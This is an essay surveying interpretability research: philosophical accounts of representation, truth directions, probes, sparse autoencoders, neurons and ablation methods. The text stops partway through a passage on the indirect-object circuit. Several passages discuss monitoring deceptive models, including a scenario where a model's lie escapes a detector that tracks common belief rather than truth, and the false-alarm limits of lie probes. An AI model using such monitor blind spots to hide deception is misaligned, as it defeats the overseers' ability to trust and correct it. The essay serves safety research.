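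Other philosophers require less of a representation. Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if describing it gives a shorter way to predict the data than listing them bit by bit, even if the predictions are imperfect. On this view, a chess program wants to protect its queen if treating it that way predicts its moves efficiently, whatever its internal workings. Frances Egan separates the mathematical function a system computes from the everyday content people attach to it. For example, a stage of vision may compute a particular function of light intensities. For Egan, "edge detector" is a helpful gloss that connects this computation to what we wanted explained, but it isn't part of the theory proper.

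Mark Sprevak examined a more radical option, fictionalism, the view that scientists talk as if the brain contained representations without believing that it does. He found serious problems with this view, one of which is that make-believe seems to require mental states with content, so the fictionalist still has to explain what content is.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what the notion of representation does for scientists, rather than what representation is. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, historians studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, describe one of its pin-and-slot parts in terms of the Moon's irregular motion. They can use this description to work out what to look for in the gears, whether or not the mechanism "really" represents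 the Moon. Richmond considers his account realist, and it does allow for error, because the borrowed structure has to match the mechanism's own causal structure.

These views ask for different evidence that a given direction represents truth:

| View | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Content by function (Shea) | The direction carries information about truth, later layers use it, and this helps explain the success that training stabilised | Nothing uses the information, or the success depends on another property that goes with truth |
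| Job description (Ramsey) | Explaining the model's answers requires the direction to stand in for truth within a larger computation | Describing the direction as a switch explains just as much |
| Real patterns (Dennett) | Treating the model as keeping track of truth predicts its conduct briefly and well | The predictions fail, or a simpler description does as well |
| Content as gloss (Egan) | The computed value lines up with truth in the model's usual setting, and calling it "truth" helps answer our question | The values don't line up, or another gloss serves the purpose better |
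| Borrowed structure (Richmond) | Logical relations between statements match causal relations in the network | The network's causal structure doesn't follow them, for example under negation |

### Harding's criteria, applied to a truth direction

Harding turns ideas that many of these philosophers share into experiments on language models, using three criteria for whether an internal state is a representation: information, use and misrepresentation. Suppose researchers give a model true and false statements and find a direction along which activation is higher for the true ones.

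*Information* requires that the activations carry information about the property, which a probe can establish. Let $Z$ be the correct label, true or false, and $h$ the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before seeing $h$, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction error $L$ on the task, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so

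$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L .$$

If half the statements are true, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so a probe with an error of 0.3 bits shows that the internal state carries at least 0.7 bits of information about $Z$. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

*Use* requires that the model rely on this information to perform its task. To test this, researchers edit the activation so that it carries less information about truth but the same information about everything else, and check whether the answers get worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might read it. The edit should make every plausible and successful truth probe less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings as before. In practice researchers can train only a sample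 of such probes, so Harding expects the result to be a matter of degree.

*Misrepresentation* requires that the state could be wrong. To test whether it is wrong in a particular case, researchers edit the activation so that the probes read the correct value and see whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model does so because it takes "waltzes" for a verb, changing the activation to indicate a noun should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

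Suppose our model affirms that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that activation along the direction is high. When the researchers reduce the activation, the model correctly answers that the wall isn't visible. By Harding's test, the model was misrepresenting the statement as true. But the result fits another explanation equally well. The direction may represent what people commonly believe, in which case the high activation was accurate, and the model may answer in line with common belief. This is a form of the disjunction problem that an engineer might face. Harding's requirement to leave other information unchanged would rule out the second explanation, but only if the researchers consider common belief as an alternative and have statements on which it differs from truth.

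Appealing to function doesn't immediately settle the case either. Tracking what writers believe helps a model predict human text, but later training may reward correct answers, which favours tracking what is true. Shea's account could support either label, depending on which stage of training stabilised the direction's role.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the misrepresentation criterion is needed. Harding includes it because representation should explain failures as well as successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular domain, so accuracy or inaccuracy alone explains nothing. Safety researchers have a practical reason to keep the criterion, since a researcher who cannot tell what would count as an error in the direction doesn't yet know what it represents.

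### Standards for beliefs

Truth is a harder case than grammar because we want a truth direction to reveal what the model believes about any subject. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for an internal state that works like a belief. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires that the readings be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, so a state that is usually wrong would explain little. The standard is hard to use alone because researchers can only test it on settled facts, and most of those share properties other than truth, such as being easy to check online and accepted by scientists. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified true and false statements with high accuracy, but the probes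 were tracking something other than truth. None of the statements contained a negation, and when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they let the probes train on other negated sentences.

*Coherence* requires that the readings fit together. A statement and its paraphrase should get the same reading, "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get a reading that fits those of its parts, and if the readings are probabilities, then

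$$p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1 .$$

Researchers can check coherence without knowing any of the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who assigns "even" a probability of 0.5 must also assign 0.5 to "odd". Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to build a method for finding beliefs, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it too was fragile under negation. The deeper problem is that other properties, such as being true in a particular novel, obey the same laws of logic as truth.

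*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects. A direction that marks truth for arithmetic but not for geography would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard partly for convenience. A model that tracked truth one way for cities and another for numbers would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use a direction found on one subject to learn what the model believes about the other. They report weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities.

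*Use* requires that the state function as a belief when the model produces its output. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should start to recommend something else, perhaps the newspaper. This test is more demanding than asking the model to label statements as true or false, because the belief has to combine with a goal. It is also difficult to apply, because researchers cannot predict the effect of changing a belief unless they know something about the model's goals. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but uses them differently.

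Accuracy corresponds closely to Harding's information criterion, and the two use criteria are also similar. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant, because a state that represents truth can always assign a statement the wrong value. They add coherence and uniformity, which in the Great Wall case would lead researchers to negate the statement, rephrase it, and try other subjects. But a state that represents common belief would pass many of these tests too, since most people who believe a statement also reject its negation. To distinguish a representation of truth from one of common belief, researchers need statements that the model has good reason to believe but most people don't believe.

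The negation experiments are several years old and used much weaker models than today's. They show how a claim about a truth direction can fail, but they don't establish whether current models have one.

### Whether a network has one true description

A truth direction is a single feature, and a larger question is whether a complete list of features would describe everything a network does. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates several ideas that researchers often treat as one. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which the essay accepts as well supported, is that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong form is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. A further assumption is that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong form and this assumption were both true, a large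 enough list of directions would fully describe the model, and one could check its safety by going through the list.

The essay gives several reasons to doubt this. Concepts don't come in natural units, so "dog" could be one feature or a combination of features for breeds. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, it needs six directions, but a larger dictionary may list all nine coloured shapes and hide how the network combines colour and shape. Some parts of the network's computation may not correspond to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program, and a network could have something similar.

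The objection with the greatest consequences for safety comes from Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or might have habits that together produce legal knight moves without storing the rule anywhere. Similarly, the program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search of possible continuations favoured it. Researchers can find where the program registers its decision, but there may be no internal element that represents the reasons.

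Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses an analogy to argue that features need not be real parts just because an SAE can rebuild the network's activations by adding them together. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. We could rebuild many words from a shared stock of columns, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. Grindrod does regard people's ability to interpret many SAE features as some evidence that they are more than this. To judge how strong that evidence is, he looks at the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where only four features in a small model are noticeably active. They seem to respond to forms of "grow", verbs ending in "-ing", first-person passages and verbs about the body. These describe the word's place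 in the sentence quite well, but most of the description comes from the "grow" feature, which hardly breaks the meaning into simpler parts. The next section takes up the experimental question of whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a form of realism that doesn't depend on SAEs. They argue that a network that generalises must have picked up some of the structure of the world, so its internal computation is already an explanation of its outputs that researchers can try to extract. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. This lets them distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. To support their realism, they adapt the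 "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

A complete list of the network's weights and operations would pass this test too, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to compress what it describes into a form that people can understand. They accept that the best compression depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, which brings them closer to the pluralism of Williams and colleagues. For example, someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who wants a guarantee. Both sides can agree that the network has one causal structure, that several descriptions of it can be correct, and that many more are wrong. They still disagree about whether one of the correct descriptions is the network's own.

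### Which safety claims need realism

This remaining disagreement makes little difference to a presence claim. If researchers show that a model carries information about whether it is under test, and that changing this information changes its behaviour, a realist will conclude that the model represents being tested, and an instrumentalist will conclude that describing it this way predicts its behaviour. Either conclusion is enough reason to distrust the test results. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis makes the similar point that doubts about complete catalogues don't prevent anyone from finding particular examples of worrying behaviour.

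Instrumentalists can also make monitoring claims, provided that the signal has been reliable in conditions similar to those in which it will be used. They differ from realists when the conditions change. Consider again a direction that might track either truth or common belief, and suppose that the two agreed on every statement tested. An instrumentalist so far has no reason to prefer either description. A realist holds that there is already a fact about which is correct, and that this fact determines how a lie detector built on the direction will behave when the model has information that people lack. Suppose the model has detected a flaw in a widely trusted piece of software, but its output describes the software to users as sound. If the direction tracks common belief, the activation along it will be high, and the detector will classify the lie as honest.

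Realism gives researchers a reason to look for this failure before it happens, because a realist has to ask which property explains the direction's role in training. Researchers still need an experiment to find out, using statements on which truth and common belief differ. An instrumentalist who cares about predictions in new conditions should want the same experiment. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee a reliable monitor, because a state that represents truth can still misrepresent whether a particular statement is true. Such errors would ruin a monitor meant to check facts, but not one meant to detect lies, which only has to track what the model takes to be true.

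A claim that a representation has been removed must distinguish the vehicle from its content. Erasing a direction removes one vehicle, but the model may have others for the same content, or may rebuild one in later training, and in either case the behaviour can return. An instrumentalist can report that the behaviour hasn't returned under the conditions tested. A realist who claims that the model no longer represents the content at all has to rule out every other vehicle.

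The choice of view matters most for claims that a model lacks a goal. Under the strong feature hypothesis, a catalogue of the model's features with no entry for a hidden goal would be evidence that the model has no such goal. If goals can be tacit, that evidence is much weaker. Bacteria, for example, behave in many ways that together serve their reproduction, without representing reproduction anywhere. A realist who counts only explicit representations could truthfully report that a model has no representation of a harmful goal while the model pursues one. On Dennett's view, the model would have the goal because treating it as having one predicts what it does, and no inspection of its parts could show otherwise. Dennett's use of the word "goal" seems better for safety, since the harm comes from what the model does. But it means that evidence of absence has to cover how the model would behave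 in situations nobody has tested, as well as the elements researchers can find inside it.

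## Observational evidence: probes, learned features and their labels

Most claims about what a model represents begin with observation. Researchers run the model on texts, record its activations, and look for patterns without changing anything. They can start from a property, such as truth, and train a probe to find it. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into parts, then try to work out what each part responds to. Both methods can produce convincing results from a network that has learned nothing, so the choice of comparison matters a lot.

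### How a probe works

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) ran several language models on sentences of one form, such as "the actor will see the chef", and recorded the activations at the full stop. They then trained separate probes to read the subject, verb and object from these activations. The subject was one of 77 occupations, so guessing it would rarely have worked, but the probes were highly accurate. The activations at the end of the sentence therefore carry information about who did what to whom.

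Most probes are linear, which means that they only compute weighted sums of the activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe turns the activation vector $x$ into a probability

$$\hat p = \sigma(b^\top x + c),$$

where $b$ is a list of weights, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $b$ and $c$ until $\hat p$ is high on examples labelled "yes" and low on those labelled "no". The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples that they kept out of its training.

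If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study a layer that represents each property $i$ by adding a vector $a_i$, scaled by the property's strength $z_i$. A probe with weights $b_i$ then reads

$$b_i^\top x = z_i\, b_i^\top a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\, b_i^\top a_j .$$

The first term is the property the probe is meant to detect, and the sum is interference from everything else in the text. To keep this interference low for every property, the layer needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of the number of properties present at once. With nonlinear methods of reading the layer, the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of properties. A layer can therefore represent a property as a direction that no linear probe reads reliably. A good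 $b_i$ must also have little overlap with the other properties' vectors, so the best direction for reading a property may differ from $a_i$, the direction along which the network writes it.

### Control tasks and dead salmon

High accuracy can mislead too, because a probe with enough parameters can learn the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking this with a control task. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always belong to category 4, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have no pattern, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

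$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, it could have got most of its score by memorising words. A small probe that scores 95% and 70% respectively is better evidence that the activations make parts of speech easy to read, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

A control task tests the probe, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on the network's training. To check this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying the same method to a network with random weights. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, its explanation of the trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned. The random network plays the role of the dead salmon in a 2009 experiment, in which neuroscientists put the fish in a brain scanner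 and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scanner measures so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

To turn this into a statistical test, researchers apply the whole method to the trained network and get a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. They then randomise the network $B$ times, repeat the method on each copy to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculate

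$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

$\hat p$ estimates how likely a score this high would be if the network had learned nothing relevant. If none of 20 random copies reaches the trained network's score, $\hat p$ is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

In this test, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. A random network still passes on the words it receives, so a probe can often learn from its activations that a review contains "terrible". The third experiment used place names and a small language model, Pythia-160m. A probe on the model's initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude.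 After random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the network. The model seems to build up some knowledge of geography as it processes a name, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has found any relation between the model's activations and the labels, while randomising a single block of layers tests what that block contributes. A significant result rules out only the alternative that the researcher chose to test. A probe that performs better on the trained model than on any random network may still be tracking common belief rather than truth, since the model could have learned either in training.

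A probe can also detect information that the network learned in training but doesn't use. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on a task for which properties such as verb tense were useless, and found that probes could still decode those properties. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed particular properties from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property. Joshi and colleagues argue similarly that an accurate probe for refusal supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer represents or computes it. Under Harding's criteria, the probe establishes that the layer carries information about refusal, but not whether the network uses that information.

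### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers can't use one to look for a goal they haven't thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appeal to safety researchers because they are trained without labels. Their design follows from the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents many more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction. These directions overlap slightly, but the properties interfere little with each other if only a few are present at a time.

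To train an SAE, researchers first record the activations $x$ at one place in the network while it reads a large amount of text. The SAE's encoder turns each $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up a few directions $d_j$ from its dictionary:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

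The function $f$ sets negative or small values to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 \,\big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the active elements, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Some designs omit this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values for each input, a method called TopK.

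This objective rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction. It doesn't measure meaning or the network's behaviour, so researchers can only hope that the sparsest accurate description of the activations is also the one the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known features, which were random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, which shows that the features could be recovered. When the features differed in frequency, as they do in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the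 features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. This bias is a problem for safety work because the features behind a dangerous behaviour may hardly ever be active in ordinary text.

### How elements get their labels

A trained SAE has thousands of unnamed elements. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. There are too many elements to label by hand, so a language model often writes the labels. Researchers then score each label by giving it to a language model along with other passages. In one version of this test, they mark some of the words, and the model uses the label to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activated the element.

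A label can describe the strongest examples perfectly and most of the others badly. Suppose an element is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. The 20 strongest examples are all requests for help with making a weapon, so the researcher labels the element "weapon requests". The full counts are:

| | Element active | Element inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon requests | 100 | 300 |
| Other passages | 900 | 98,700 |

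The label fits all 20 of the top examples but only 100 of the 1,000 passages that activate the element. The other 900 might be chemistry lessons and articles about hunting. The element also misses 300 of the 400 weapon requests. Raising the threshold to count only activations as strong as the top 20 makes every detection correct, but the element then catches just 5% of the requests. The label might still fairly describe the element's main effect, since strong activations change the rebuilt vector more than weak ones, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the element detects weapon requests.

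Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often real elements miss text that they should respond to. They took elements from a dictionary of about a million for the model Gemma 2 2B, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated each element, and checked whether the new passages activated it too. Most elements did well, but of 1,347 with excellent interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages did not explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate an element as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples.

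The sparsity term is one cause of these gaps. If a dictionary contains one element for mathematics and another for algebra, activating both on a page of algebra incurs a larger penalty than activating one. The SAE can reduce the penalty by leaving the mathematics element inactive whenever the algebra element is active. Someone who looks only at the mathematics element's top examples won't notice that it fails to activate on algebra. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

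### SAEs on random networks

Labels for SAE features can also score well when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained model's weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the activations no longer carried consistent information about the text.

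The labels for the random networks were mostly correct. Elements in these networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, so a label such as "the word 'bank'" is accurate and easy to check. In trained networks, elements in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The usual score doesn't measure this difference. A high score shows that an element responds predictably to something in the text, which can be true even if the network has learned nothing.

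Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder's weights, which largely determine what passages activate each element. In a third they let the dictionary directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

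The third version is less restrictive than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target at a right angle to its starting point. Both studies give strong reasons to distrust the scores, but they don't show that SAEs never find anything real. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained transformers than from random ones.

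### Whether two dictionaries agree

If SAEs discovered the network's own parts, dictionaries of different sizes should at least be compatible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Of the 1,536 elements in one dictionary, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such elements to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information rather than describing the same information more coarsely.

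Other elements in larger dictionaries were finer versions of elements in smaller ones. For example, earlier researchers had found that an element for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, including one for digits. Larger dictionaries also combined elements, as in the coloured shapes of the previous section. To separate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a large dictionary. It broke an "Einstein" element into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, but it suggests that at least some elements in large dictionaries are compounds.

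Even dictionaries of the same size may contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 elements on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that 30% of the features were shared. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of elements between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. Their dictionaries were mostly much smaller and were trained with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to give more stable results than TopK. So the overlap depends heavily on how the SAEs are designed. TopK did best at finding the known features in the artificial data, which makes its instability on real models harder to dismiss.

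*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides the most optimistic recent evidence. It proves that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, then under certain conditions larger SAEs will recover more of those features, starting with the most common. The paper tests this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 elements also appeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,000 elements. Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew but came back when they grew further, so splitting may partly be a problem of intermediate sizes. It is not yet known whether the same holds for models that generate text.

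A feature that recurs across starting weights, sizes and datasets is a better candidate for a real part of the network than one that appears once. But Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that rare features are learned last, and Korznikov and colleagues saw the same pattern in artificial data. An SAE could therefore capture a model's common features well and still miss the one an auditor is looking for.

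Every dictionary also leaves a residue, the part of the activations it fails to rebuild. When Leask and colleagues made their dictionary 128 times larger, its average error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, with smaller gains at each doubling towards the end. With the largest dictionary, putting the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2 preserved about 98% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. That figure is an average over ordinary text, so a mechanism that matters on one prompt in a million could lie entirely within the residue without changing it.

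### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons often measured the MLP's output vector, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons, when they should have measured the neurons' individual activations. Using the activations reduced the number of units needed to account for a behaviour by a factor of about 100. With a better method for choosing the neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. That is about as many units as an SAE would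 need, and using neurons avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. The test replaced the other neurons' activations with averages, so it provides causal evidence of the kind discussed in the next section.

Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. For language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse,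 easy to describe and predictable, with exceptions such as a "Colorado" neuron that has a rare "Tornado" mode.

Part of the disagreement is about what determines a neuron's meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (the apostle John). The questions seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. The existing automatic label describes only when the neuron is active, and doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires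 changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

A model's whole computation can be too long to follow even when each neuron is readable. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the selected neurons in one large model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions how much interpretability results depend on the texts researchers choose. The original hope was to foresee unexpected behaviour in new situations, but a neuron that serves one function in the sampled texts may serve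 another elsewhere.

These results make neurons a sensible starting point. Neurons belong to the network itself, so they don't vary with the settings of an SAE, and the MLP's output is an exact sum of their contributions. Using an SAE is now justified only if it shows something that the neurons don't. But researchers can be wrong about a neuron's role, as they can about an SAE element's, and attention heads need a separate explanation. Even if each neuron is described well, someone reading the list might not notice a plan that emerges from thousands of neurons.

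### From observation to monitoring

Some of these doubts matter much less for a monitoring claim. Like blood flow in a brain scan, the signal a probe detects can be useful even if the model never uses it, or if a random network would carry it too. If a random network does carry it, though, the information was probably easy to get from the text, and a classifier run on the text might work just as well. A monitor is worth having if it detects something the text doesn't reveal, like the probes in the introduction that detected whether a backdoor's trigger was active.

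Demand for such monitors is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully breaking models down into understandable parts to work with nearer-term safety uses, including monitoring activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

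In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them by their activations and outputs without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice when good examples exist, and neurons are most useful for problems that don't have any yet.

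Any monitor is vulnerable to differences between the conditions in which it is tested and those in which it is used. The truth probes in the previous section worked well until researchers added the word "not" to the statements. Researchers usually have to train lie detectors on lies they told the model to produce, and a model that lies without being told to may do so differently. False alarms are also a problem when deception is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. A developer who relies on such a probe should therefore report how often it raises false alarms in ordinary use, along with the kinds of deception, the languages and the model version on which it was tested.

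## Evidence from removing and replacing components

To find out whether a network uses a component, a researcher has to change the component and see what happens to the output. Most claims to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour rest on such experiments. Unlike probes, these experiments provide causal evidence, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the component.

### What to put in a component's place

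Researchers can ablate an attention head in several ways while a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. *Resampling ablation*, a form of patching, replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the model on the changed sentence and copying in the head's output from the original to see whether this restores the prediction "Mary".

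| Method | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The rest of the network needed something in the output, perhaps only its usual average |
| Mean ablation | It needed information that varies across the reference prompts |
| Resampling ablation | It needed information that differs between the two prompts |
| Patching the original value into a changed run | This output is enough to bring the behaviour back, given everything else in that run |

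Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Mean and resampling ablation usually keep activations closer to their normal range. They also preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as the need for a name as the next word. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that detect the language.

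A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and *sufficient* if restoring it in a changed run brings the behaviour back. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a later component responds only if heads A and B are both working. Removing either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the later component instead responds when either head is working, removing A alone has no effect, but restoring either head brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying both directions for this reason. They also warn that a late component can look sufficient by itself when its output already includes what earlier components computed.

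### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues tested the model on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where it has to name the person who receives the drink (the indirect object). To measure its success, they subtracted the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this margin averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

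To trace the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with a method they called *path patching*. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only one chosen target, such as the final scores or a later head. This separates a head's direct effect on the target from effects that pass through other heads. They ended up with 26 heads, which carry out roughly this procedure:

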